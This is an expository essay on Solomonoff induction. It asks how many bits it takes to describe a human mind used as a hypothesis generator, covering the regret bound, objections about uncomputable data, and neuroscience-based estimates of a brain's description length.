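# A human mind as hypothesis generator in Solomonoff induction: how long its description is and when that length matters

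## What does it mean to put a human mind inside Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method takes every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages their predictions. No physical computer can carry it out, so people study it as an ideal.

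Solomonoff induction includes every program, so it includes programs that simulate people. One of them simulates a scientist who looks at the data, thinks up hypotheses and writes down odds for the next observation. Solomonoff induction can therefore match whatever that scientist can work out, after a one-time penalty for the length of the scientist's description in bits. Whether the penalty matters depends on that length.

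### Predicting a sequence

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012), a tutorial for lay readers, gives the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people would say that 9 comes next, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5, 7 for the first four values of n, and then gives 33. Anyone who makes a prediction therefore needs some preference among rules that they held before seeing the data. Bayesian statisticians call this preference a prior.

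This problem covers much more than number puzzles. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can restate any inductive question as the prediction of a sequence, whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven. The data don't have to be neatly sorted. In Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the sequence is the raw feed of a robot's webcam, at 66 million bits a frame and 60 frames a second. Once everything is in binary, the task is always to state a probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far.

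A predictor is any fixed rule for doing this. A classic example is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M ones and N zeros gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next bit is a one. The probability ν(x) that a predictor ν gives to a whole string x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit of x, given the bits before it. Laplace's rule gives the string 000 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and 010 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

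Log loss is a standard way to score a predictor on a given string. The loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero bits, 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/1024 gives ten. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over the string is −log₂ ν(x).

### Measuring a hypothesis in bits

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple abstract computer, now known as a Turing machine. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when their input begins with a description of it. Solomonoff induction uses one fixed universal machine, called the reference machine, U. A program is a string of bits given to U as input.

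The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a short loop can print, with a thousand random digits. The shortest program for the random digits has to spell them out, which takes about 3,300 bits. Similarly, for a predictor ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities.

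A reasoner often already has some information, b. The conditional complexity K(x|b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given b as input. If b has nothing to do with x, K(x|b) is about equal to K(x). If x consists of one long, intricate passage repeated many times and b contains a single copy, K(x|b) is tiny however large K(x) is, because the program only has to find the passage in b and copy it repeatedly.

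All these lengths depend on the choice of U, as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Given two reference machines U and V, someone can write an interpreter that lets U run V's programs, and then put that interpreter in front of any program for V. Hence K_U(x) can exceed K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length, and the same holds in the other direction with a second interpreter. So there is a constant c, which depends on the two machines and not on x, such that

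|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The length of the interpreter is the translation constant. In a toy example from *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, the seven bits 1011000 make a universal machine behave like a machine that squares numbers. If the next bits are 101010, which is 42 in binary, the machine squares 42. To square 43, only the last bit has to change. Real translation constants can be much larger than seven bits, and people disagree about how reassuring a constant of unknown size is.

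### The universal prior

Turning lengths into probabilities takes one precaution. Suppose every string of bits counted as a program and had weight 2^(−length). The programs 0 and 1 would get a half each, and the program 01 would already push the total to 1.25. The usual remedy, as Arbital's dialogue explains, is a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. If 0111 is a program, 01110 is not. A result known as Kraft's inequality then guarantees that all the weights together come to at most 1. (K stands for this prefix-free version from here on.)

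A program's weight can also be pictured as the chance that a stream of coin flips, fed to the reference machine with heads as 1 and tails as 0, spells out that program. For a program of n bits, the chance is 2^(−n). Each extra bit halves it, so an 8-bit program outweighs a 34-bit one by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

The universal prior combines every predictor with its weight:

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

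The probability of the data x, written ξ(x), is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the predictors give it, with shorter predictors weighted more heavily. (It is only loosely an average, because the weights may sum to less than 1.) The forecast for the next bit comes from comparing ξ for x followed by 1 with ξ for x followed by 0. Every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, so enough evidence can make up for a low starting weight. The sum has to include programs that stall and never finish a prediction, so some probability is lost at each step, but rescaling the two values of ξ corrects the forecast. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a version without probabilistic predictors, which adds up 2^(−length) over the programs whose output begins with x. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

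A small example shows how a predictor's length trades off against its fit to the data. Consider two predictors of the 20-bit string 01010101010101010101. The first treats every bit as a fair coin flip. The second predicts with certainty that the bits alternate, starting with 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the first takes 5 bits to program and the second takes 12.

| Bits seen | Coin: weight × probability | Alternating: weight × probability | Ratio |
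|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^(−5) | 2^(−12) | 128 to 1 for the coin |
| 4 | 2^(−9) | 2^(−12) | 8 to 1 for the coin |
| 7 | 2^(−12) | 2^(−12) | even |
| 20 | 2^(−25) | 2^(−12) | 8,192 to 1 for alternating |

The alternating rule's program is seven bits longer than the coin's, so it starts with 1/128 of the coin's weight. Each new bit of data halves the coin's weight and leaves the alternating rule's unchanged, so the two are equal after seven observations. At that point their mixture gives the next alternation a probability of 0.75, and after twenty observations it gives 0.99994. A predictor's weight in the mixture depends only on the sum of its program length and its log loss, so one bit of either has the same effect. If the string had broken the pattern even once, the alternating rule's weight would have dropped to zero, and a longer program that allows for exceptions would have had to replace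 it.

None of this is computable. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which of the shorter candidates will ever finish running, and no algorithm can determine that in general. A deeper obstacle, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is chosen to be one to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit at every step, even though some other program predicts the sequence perfectly. A predictor that eventually does as well as every computable rival therefore cannot itself be computable, and any approximation that a real machine could run gives up that universality.

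Any claim about humans inside Solomonoff induction concerns an idealized predictor with unlimited time and memory. Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a program that needs a trillion years to simulate one minute of thought has the same weight as a program of the same length that finishes at once.

### Three places for a human

The most literal way to include a human is as one term in the sum. Let H be a program that simulates a person in a room, shows the person the data, and converts what the person writes into probabilities. H includes the conversion because a simulated brain alone does not output numbers the mixture could use. The length of the whole program, K(H), is the human's description length. In Arbital's dialogue the person is the mathematician Terence Tao, and Solomonoff induction can fall behind him by at most about as many bits as it takes to specify him.

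We can add such a program, H, to the toy example with a length of 1,000 bits, which is far too short to be realistic. Any competent person will spot the alternation after a few bits and bet heavily on it, but H starts 988 bits behind the 12-bit rule and can never narrow the gap, because the rule has no prediction loss. The term for H matters only when the data contain a pattern that the person would notice and the shorter programs miss.

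A human could instead serve as the reference machine, which determines how long each hypothesis's description is. Someone with enough paper and patience can follow the rules of any Turing machine, so a person can in principle act as a universal machine whose programs are instructions in English. A hypothesis is then simple if one can explain it to the person briefly, which may greatly change how hypotheses rank. Yudkowsky's dialogue in Arbital compares two explanations of the rainbow, the optics of light in raindrops and a sign from Jehovah that the Flood will not return. A child understands the second at once, while people usually don't learn the first until undergraduate physics. As a computer program, however, the optics is shorter, because a program for Jehovah has to specify an entire mind, with memory, anger and plans. With a human as the reference machine, most of that mind is built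 in, so describing another takes few extra bits. The remaining bits are now in the translation constant between the human and a plain Turing machine, and someone who wants to justify the human machine from the plain one still has to account for them.

The third place is background information, which is whatever the reasoner has before the data to be predicted arrive. In the same dialogue, a sceptic named Ashley objects to the verdict on Jehovah by pointing out that Abraham Lincoln was also a complicated mechanism, with a hundred trillion synapses, and nobody doubts the history books on that ground. A reasoner who has already learned to model human minds should be able to reuse the model. In the formula, K(ν|b) replaces K(ν), where b includes a description of a human. Rathmanner and Hutter give two ways to supply b, either as an extra input to the reference machine or as earlier data placed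 in front of x, and consider them nearly equivalent in theory. Either way, the program H has a short description given b, because most of it can be copied from b.

This resembles the second option but differs in how it affects hypotheses that don't need the human. A program that has b available can ignore it, so the 12-bit alternating rule remains about as short as before. If the human *is* the machine, every hypothesis has to be expressed in the human's language, including those that take one line on a plain Turing machine but bewilder a person.

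A human's description is finite whichever place the human takes, and the mathematics alone guarantees little more than that. The description is much longer than a 12-bit rule, but it might be short compared with a long record. If Tao takes a petabyte to specify, as the dialogue supposes for the sake of argument, the robot's webcam delivers that many bits in about 23 days. But most of those pixels are easy to predict without a person's help, so comparing the description with the raw quantity of data understates how much its length matters. Its length, K(H), should instead be compared with the log loss that the person's ideas save over what shorter programs would have achieved without him.

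## What does the guarantee of matching a human cost?

Solomonoff induction can fall behind a simulated person by at most K(H) bits of log loss, and the proof takes three lines. Write ν_H(x) for the probability that the program H gives to the data x. No term in the universal prior is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as H's term alone. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides, and then moving H's loss across, gives the result:

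ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(H)) ν_H(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν_H(x) + K(H)

(loss of ξ) − (loss of H) ≤ K(H)

The bound holds for every sequence x, even one chosen by an adversary to make the inductor (the predictor that uses ξ) predict badly. Sterkenburg calls the difference in the last line the regret, and proves more generally that any mixture's regret relative to one of its members is at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight. Rescaling ξ to make up for stalled programs doesn't weaken the bound, because it can only raise the probability of the bit that occurred.

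H's share of the mixture starts out at about 2^(−K(H)) and doubles whenever H gives the next bit twice the probability that the mixture gives it. A share can't exceed 1, so it can double only about K(H) times unless it shrinks in between. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes each doubling as a bit "spent permanently", which is slightly too strong. H's share shrinks whenever the mixture predicts better than H, and the mixture can then lose the same bits again. K(H) limits the mixture's net loss to H at any moment, but its losses on the occasions when the human did better may add up to much more. The inductor also doesn't have to end up agreeing with the human. Sterkenburg points out that one predictor in a mixture can converge on the right answers for some sequence while the mixture as a whole does not.

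*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives an argument that, in essence, a cleverer choice of weights could not improve the guarantee of matching a human. Any weighting that a short program can compute gives a predictor with description length K at most 2^(−K) of the total weight, up to a constant factor. A weighting could assign half the total weight to the human predictor H, but the program for that weighting would have to contain H, so it would itself be about K(H) bits long.

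### From ideas to odds

So far H has been a predictor, but people are better at having ideas than at quoting odds on a bit. The construction can allow for this. Let the simulated person only propose hypotheses, each written as a program h that gives its own probabilities ν_h(x). A simulation with no randomness would propose the same thing every time, so H runs it once for every possible setting of some random digits and counts how often each hypothesis comes out. That frequency is q_H(h), the generator distribution. H then averages:

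ν_H(x) = Σ_h q_H(h) ν_h(x)

The person never has to do any Bayesian arithmetic, because the sum does it. Hypotheses that fit the data come to dominate ν_H, just as good programs come to dominate ξ.

The same step as before (a sum is at least as large as any one of its terms) now gives a bound for each idea the person might have:

loss of ξ ≤ loss of h + K(H) + log₂(1/q_H(h))

Describing h by way of the human therefore takes K(H) bits to specify the person and another log₂(1/q_H(h)) bits to pick h out of what the person proposes. Picking out an idea that occurs to the person one time in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and picking out one that occurs one time in a million takes about 20. The person needs to be specified only once. If a record takes up fifty unrelated subjects in turn, and H, asked afresh at the start of each, hits on the right theory one time in a thousand, the total is K(H)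 plus about 500 bits. Whether this is shorter than stating a hypothesis directly depends on the hypothesis.

Some of the programs a person proposes will contain mistakes and never finish. No algorithm could screen out all of them, but H doesn't need to, because a program that stalls only wastes its share of q_H. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) states the first line of the proof, up to a constant factor, for semimeasures, which are predictors whose probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1.

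The bound is useful only if ν_H(x) is high, so the simulated person has to predict well for the whole record. A real person in a sealed room would get tired within hours and start behaving strangely within months. But Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time, so H can save the person's state on the first morning and restart from it before every prediction. This keeps fatigue and slow changes in character from building up. Each new copy gets a notebook containing what earlier copies learned, along with any mistakes they wrote down, so the copies should check each other's work. The room also needs unlimited paper and time, and preferably a computer. Nobody could assign odds by hand to the four billion raw bits in each second of webcam video, but a person might write a program that does.

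H also needs a rule for reading off probabilities. The probabilities of 0 and 1 must not add up to more than 1, and neither may be zero. If the person ever gives zero probability to what then happens, his log loss is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit on loss from then on. One simple remedy is to replace every stated probability p with 0.999p + 0.0005, which adds at most 0.0015 bits of loss per step and caps the loss on any single step at 11 bits. All of this counts towards K(H) but adds little, because a page of instructions pinned to the wall is about 20,000 bits and the person's description is far longer.

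### An infant and a mathematician

Yudkowsky estimates the size of two such programs. The first is a newborn. Human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, and he supposes that the part which tells a brain how to wire itself in response to what it senses is effectively a program of 7.5 or perhaps 75 megabytes (600 million bits). The second is the adult Terence Tao in a simulated room, at a petabyte. Yudkowsky concludes that the inductor shouldn't make more than "a quadrillion bits of error" relative to Tao, but a petabyte is a quadrillion bytes, so the bound is eight quadrillion bits. How far to trust either size estimate is a separate question.

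We can convert a loss in bits into a length of time by assuming a rate at which the inductor falls behind the human. Two of the rates below come from the dialogue. Sixty bits a second is the data rate in an example about an odd reference machine, and a megabit a second is a character's estimate of how much visual information remains after the first stages of human visual processing.

| Excess loss per second | Infant (6 × 10⁸ bits) | Tao (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) |
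|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 19 years | 250 million years |
| 60 bits | 116 days | 4.2 million years |
| 1 million bits | 10 minutes | 250 years |

These are upper bounds. The inductor would lose a full bit on every bit that arrives only if it guessed at random while the person foresaw every bit. In practice, much shorter programs also predict most of the pixels, and they start doing so long before H's weight matters. Yudkowsky expects the real shortfall against Tao to be far below the bound, partly because he thinks some very short programs may contain better reasoners than Tao.

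The ceilings limit bits directly and time only indirectly, so a small advantage can last very long. Yudkowsky's own figures don't quite guarantee his claim that one second of webcam video is enough for the inductor to predict almost all of the next frame at least as well as a baby would. The camera delivers about 124 million pixels a second, so at one bit of excess loss per pixel the baby's 600 million bits last nearly five seconds, and at a thousandth of a bit per pixel they last 80 minutes. The proof also doesn't determine when the excess loss occurs. The inductor could match the person for a decade and then fall behind when the data turn to a subject that only the person understands.

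The human also adds nothing to the guarantee when the record is too short. A program that treats every bit as a fair coin flip is only a few bits long and loses exactly one bit per bit of data, so the inductor's total loss on n bits is never more than n plus those few bits. The bound through H is H's own loss plus K(H). If the record is shorter than about K(H) bits, this bound is worse than the coin-flip bound even when the person makes no errors. If Tao's description is a petabyte long, including him in the mixture doesn't improve the guarantee for any record shorter than a petabyte.

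### Worlds that no program can generate

Every hypothesis in the mixture is a program, which seems to assume that the world is computable. *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), a mailing-list discussion among the computer engineer Wei Dai, Yudkowsky and the researcher Abram Demski, starts from this objection. Demski and Dai both thought that an uncomputable universe is at least conceivable, and that a truly universal prior should allow for it.

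Yudkowsky replied that the inductor is competing with people's reasoning about the universe, whatever the universe is like. If someone's way of forming expectations is computable, it is in the mixture, even if what they are reasoning about is not computable. On this view, the terms in the sum are ways of reasoning, not possible worlds as the objection assumed. Sterkenburg similarly distinguishes reliable predictors, which converge on the truth whenever it is computable, from optimal ones, which do about as well as any computable rival on any data. Only reliability requires an assumption about the world, since the regret bound that establishes optimality is proved without one.

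Suppose someone finds a box that always answers correctly whether a given program will halt. No program can work out all the box's answers in advance, and neither can a person whose thinking is computable. But the person could notice that the box has never been wrong and start using its answers to predict something else, such as which conjectures mathematicians will go on to prove. The mixture also contains a program that reads the answers from the record and uses them in the same way. The inductor may have no hypothesis that amounts to "this box solves the halting problem", but its predictions will still score at most K(H) bits worse than those of the person who believes it.

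Dai had put forward a harder case in 2008. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that eventually halts. These "Busy Beaver" numbers grow faster than any computable function. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. A mathematician who recognizes the pattern will remain confident that another zero is coming, however long a run of ones lasts. Dai argued that the inductor will come to doubt this, because "ones from here on" is such a short program.

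Yudkowsky's answer was to ask the mathematician repeatedly for the probability that the *next* symbol is a zero. Her answers form a computable predictor, so the inductor predicts about as well as she does. If she is certain that a zero will eventually appear, but her probabilities shrink so fast that together they don't imply certainty, she is contradicting herself. If her belief in an eventual zero is supposed to count separately, someone should ask the inductor about that separately too.

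Her knowledge gives her only a small advantage in log loss, as a simple rule shows. The rule assigns a zero the probability 1/(t + 1) at the t-th step of a run of ones. The probability of N ones in a row is then 1/(N + 1), which approaches 0 as N grows, so the probability of an eventual zero stays at 1. A run of a million ones adds about 20 bits to the rule's log loss. The rule is a very short program and uses no information about Busy Beavers. So Dai may well be right that the probability the inductor assigns to an eventual zero falls during a long run, but this adds to its log loss only when the zero arrives, and even then its total loss stays within the bound.

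All of this assumes that the person is computable. Dai asked what would happen if a human could "augment himself with uncomputable physics" and think uncomputable thoughts. Then there would be no program H, and so no K(H). The earlier argument still works if the augmentation is a box whose outputs appear in the data, but the guarantee no longer holds if the augmentation is inside the person's head and leaves no trace in the record.

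### Wrong guesses and lost bets

The guarantee also depends on log loss and fails under some other scoring rules. In the same discussion, Dai imagines a being that can compute the inductor's predictions and always supplies the opposite symbol. If the score is the number of correct guesses, the inductor scores zero, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Dai concludes that the inductor is safe under this scoring rule only when the data come from a computable source.

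Yudkowsky expected that in such a case the inductor's probabilities would move towards 50 per cent, so that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the sequence as coin flips. He was right. The inductor gives each actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, while someone predicting coin flips loses exactly one. By the bound, the inductor's total loss can exceed that person's by only a few bits over the whole infinite sequence, so the excess per symbol must approach zero.

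Dai's next example needs no adversary. The data are again runs of ones, this time of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, separated by zeros. At each step a player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if a zero comes and nothing otherwise. Someone who recognizes the sequence will always bet on 1, because the runs soon become so long that the payments from a single run total far more than 1. The inductor bets on 0 wherever it gives a zero a probability above 2^(−100). That includes every place a short enough program can pick out from the record, such as the point where a run reaches twice the length of the one before. Once the runs are long enough, no zero ever comes at those places, so the inductor keeps forgoing a payment at each one, without end.

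I think this example succeeds, but it doesn't contradict the bound. To justify always betting on 1 by quoting odds, the player would have to assign every zero a probability below 2^(−100), and would then lose more than 100 bits each time a zero came. He wins by proving that one strategy pays better than another, without being able to compute the odds. The inductor is sure to match only a person's stated probabilities, and people can sometimes act well on things they can prove but can't express as probabilities.

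*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* takes the point further with a version of Berry's paradox. Take any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, and consider the smallest number to which P assigns less than some tiny probability. That description is short, so by Occam's razor the number should get a substantial probability, but under P it doesn't. The argument works against every P, so no formal prior can give appropriate weight to everything that people can describe. One commenter objects that a description shouldn't count if nobody can compute the number from it. Even if the paradox holds, it weakens the claim that Solomonoff induction is the *ideal* form of reasoning but doesn't change the comparison with a computable human.

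### Only as good as the human?

A more ordinary objection is that the guarantee is relative. The bound through H ensures only that Solomonoff induction falls at most K(H) bits behind human reasoning, which is not useful for subjects that humans predict badly. Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will work, but tried to show that it works if any method does.

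The complaint is correct about H's term, but the inductor has the same guarantee against every other program at once, so a person's limits don't limit the inductor. We single out the human because we have some idea of how good people are. Most programs of a given length are useless, and nobody knows what the best of them can do, whereas there is a long public record of what people have worked out from data.

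The person in the room is also better placed than any living forecaster, because with a computer and unlimited time he could approximate Solomonoff induction fairly well by searching through programs in order of length. But he would have to stop at some point and state his odds, so he is still a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument a sequence can be built to defeat him. On that sequence, the inductor gets a better guarantee from the coin-flip program than from him.

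## How many bits describe a human mind directly?

Nobody has written a program that simulates a human mind, so estimates of K(H) count the data such a program would have to contain, such as a list of synapses, or a genome plus the contents of a memory. They range from about a hundred million bits to about four quadrillion. Some of that range comes from uncertainty about biology, but most comes from the choice of whom to describe. Copying one particular person synapse by synapse takes far more bits than specifying somebody who could do the same work.

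### Upper bounds, and why nobody can prove lower ones

The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x). Because K is uncomputable, no algorithm can rule out a shorter program in general.

Proof doesn't help much either, because Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every fixed set of sound axioms has a ceiling L above which nobody can use those axioms to prove a lower bound on K(x) for any particular string x. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search procedure and the number L, which takes little more than log₂ L bits to write, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string that has no program that short, which is a contradiction, so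 the search can never succeed. The usual axioms of mathematics are brief, and on any convenient reference machine the ceiling is probably some thousands of bits, so nobody will be able to use them to prove that a given brain takes even a megabyte to describe.

A counting argument gives a weaker kind of lower limit. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. If n details of a brain came out like coin flips, then almost certainly no program much shorter than n bits produces all of them. A lower limit on a brain's complexity therefore depends on how much of the brain is due to chance.

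### Copying the wiring

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. A full list of synapses has to give each one's strength and the neurons it connects.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how finely a brain sets the strengths of its synapses. In hippocampal tissue from three rats, they looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre makes onto the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same signals on either side, so any difference in their size reflects the brain's imprecision. The sizes nearly matched, with a typical spread of 8.3 per cent of the mean, while synapses in general varied in size by a factor of 60. The researchers divided that range into steps wide enough for an observer to put a synapse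 in the right one 69 per cent of the time. Each step is about 17 per cent larger than the one below, so about 26 steps fit, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 4.5 bits. The sample was only about twenty pairs from one region of the rat brain, but the strengths don't take up most of the bits in the list.

Most of the bits specify which neuron connects to which. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that naming one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Adding 4.7 bits for each synapse's strength gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 520 terabytes.

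This list is easy to shorten. A neuron's synapses have no natural order, so listing a thousand of them wastes log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8.5 bits per synapse. A neuron also can't connect to every other neuron. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats a synapse's location as a choice among the targets where it could grow. If a fibre comes within reach of only 10,000 neurons, naming one takes 13 bits instead of 37. Savings like these might shorten the list by a factor of several, but they won't shorten it by a factor of a million.

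The level of detail makes a larger difference. Gwern Branwen's essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates of the storage needed to simulate a brain at different scales. A map of 100,000 brain regions and ten million connections takes 30 megabytes. A network of spiking neurons takes 8,000 terabytes, about fifteen times the figure above, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume ten times as many synapses and allow eight bytes for each. Tracking every molecule takes 3 × 10²⁶ bytes. The regional map is almost certainly too coarse to produce thought, and a molecular record consists mostly of random thermal motion that thought doesn't depend on. Branwen considers the spiking network the most likely level, and a list of synapses is a reasonable substitute for it.

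### Growing a brain instead

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, the 750 megabytes that Yudkowsky started from. Zador's list of targets is about 600,000 times longer than the genome. A worm with 302 neurons could in principle carry its whole wiring diagram in its DNA. The human genome is too small for that, a restriction Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, and he concludes that it must contain rules for wiring instead.

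*Lost in translation* infers from the same gap that much of the brain's architecture must differ from person to person. This doesn't quite follow, because a simple rule like "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size that is identical in everyone. The gap limits the complexity of the wiring that people share through their genes, but not the amount of it.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much such rules can compress the wiring of artificial neural networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, and alternated this with training a second network of about 2,000 parameters to generate the first one's weights. The small network takes a pair of binary labels for two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The generated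 network identified 94 per cent of new digits correctly with no further training, against about 98 per cent for ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold reached 76 per cent, against 89 per cent for ordinary training. The small network describes *some* network that recognizes digits, not the exact weights that training produced, and this takes much less information than describing a particular network. These compressions are hundreds-fold at most, so they make a 600,000-fold compression of innate wiring more plausible but don't show that it is possible.

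Much of the genome may have no function. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) treats 98 per cent of it as junk, partly because closely related species can have very different amounts of DNA, and estimates the rest at about 10⁸ bits. This is 12.5 megabytes, within the range Yudkowsky supposed for a newborn. If 10 per cent of the genome were functional instead of 2 per cent, the figure would be 6 × 10⁸ bits.

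Smith's next estimate is much lower, at 6 or 81 kilobytes. He estimates that the network of interacting proteins in human cells contains 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on how one models it, and that 2 per cent of this makes humans intelligent when other animals are not. But this covers only the information needed to turn an animal into a human, which is the conditional complexity K(human|animal). A program that starts from nothing must also describe the animal.

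A genome isn't a program by itself either. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare it to the compressed variables of a generative model, which development decodes into an organism. The length of a compressed file bounds K(x) only if one adds the length of the decompressor. Here the decompressor is a fertilized egg in a womb, together with the chemistry that governs both. K(x) doesn't count running time, so a program can simulate the chemistry from physical laws, which are short. But the program must also describe the egg's contents, which are not in the DNA. Giving the concentrations of 100,000 kinds of molecule to 20 bits each would add two million bits, and the egg's internal structure would add an unknown amount. The program doesn't need the exact position of every molecule, because any healthy egg will do.

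### What a lifetime adds

A newborn can't propose scientific hypotheses, so the program must also supply an upbringing. A full recording of twenty years of waking life, or about 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds, would take many bits. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives the output of the colour-sensitive cells in one eye as about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, and at that rate the recording would be over a hundred times longer than the list of synapses. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the eye at only 10⁶ bits a second, and the flow into the visual cortex at 10⁴. (A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue puts the retina's output at 100 megabits a second, a hundred times higher.) Even at 10⁴ bits a second, twenty years come to 4 × 10¹² bits. The recording would also stop matching what the simulated child should see as soon as the child looked in a different direction from the original.

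People retain very little of this stream. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how much people remembered after reading text or looking at pictures, and converted their scores into bits. Branwen reports that the readers retained 1.2 bits a second and the picture viewers 2.3. These rates give 1.8 and 3.4 billion bits over the 1.5 billion waking seconds in seventy years. Landauer also allowed for forgetting. If someone gains 2 bits a second and loses a billionth of what they have stored every second, the total levels off at 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes.

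Smith thinks such measurements, once corrected, give at least 10¹⁰ bits, and he finds even 10¹³ plausible, though his highest figures depend on the reported feats of a single memory prodigy. The more serious problem is that Landauer measured what people can recall or recognize in a test. A mathematician's sense of which lemma is worth trying and the ability to judge distances by eye would hardly show up.

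Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate one part of this knowledge in more detail. They suppose that an adult English speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that placing each meaning in a 300-dimensional space takes one bit per dimension, which makes 12 million bits. Remembering how the words sound takes another 400,000 bits. Syntax takes only about 700, which they get by counting the possible parses of each of 111 textbook sentences and adding up the bits needed to select the right ones. Their total is 12.5 million bits, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million. They leave out several kinds of knowledge, including how people use language in context. Their figures also measure what a learner adds by choosing among possibilities, so they don't include the bits needed to describe the learner.

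A much-discussed figure for behaviour, 10 bits a second, comes from Zheng and Meister's survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Over the waking hours of seventy years, the rate comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about two gigabytes. A file of that size could hold the outcome of everything a person ever did, but it wouldn't describe her mind, because it wouldn't include her responses to questions nobody had asked her. A hypothesis generator has to respond to data that the person never saw.

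| What the estimate counts | Arithmetic | Bits | What a program would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and strengths of all synapses | 10¹⁴ × (37 + 4.7) | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | Rules for how neurons behave |
| Strengths alone | 10¹⁴ × 4.7 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | The wiring |
| Visual input to the cortex over 20 years | 4.2 × 10⁸ s × 10⁴ | 4 × 10¹² | The newborn, and a world that responds to it |
| Outcomes of behaviour over 70 years | 1.5 × 10⁹ s × 10 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | Responses to anything new |
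| Whole genome | 3 × 10⁹ × 2 | 6 × 10⁹ | An egg, a womb and an upbringing |
| Long-term memory | 2 per s ÷ 10⁻⁹ per s | 2 × 10⁹ | The brain that uses it, and its skills |
| Genome without junk | 2% of 6 × 10⁹ | 10⁸ | An egg, a womb and an upbringing |
| Language | Mostly 40,000 × 300 × 1 | 1.25 × 10⁷ | The learner |

Only the list of synapses is close to a complete description of a mind. The smaller figures have to be combined, and how to combine them depends on the target.

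### One person, or anyone who will do

An exact copy of Terence Tao needs the whole list of synapses, which takes 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, about half the petabyte that Yudkowsky allowed for him. Growing Tao from his genome wouldn't avoid the long description, because the program would have to include the experiences that shaped him and every chance event in the growth of his brain.

Solomonoff induction doesn't need Tao, though. Let A be the set of all predictors that would serve as well, including simulations of many different people. Their combined weight in the universal prior is

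w(A) = Σ_{ν in A} 2^(−K(ν))

A's part of the sum for ξ(x) is w(A) times a weighted average of the probabilities that A's members give to x. Minus the logarithm of an average is never more than the average of minus the logarithms, so the proof for H carries over to the whole set:

loss of ξ ≤ (average loss in A) + log₂(1/w(A))

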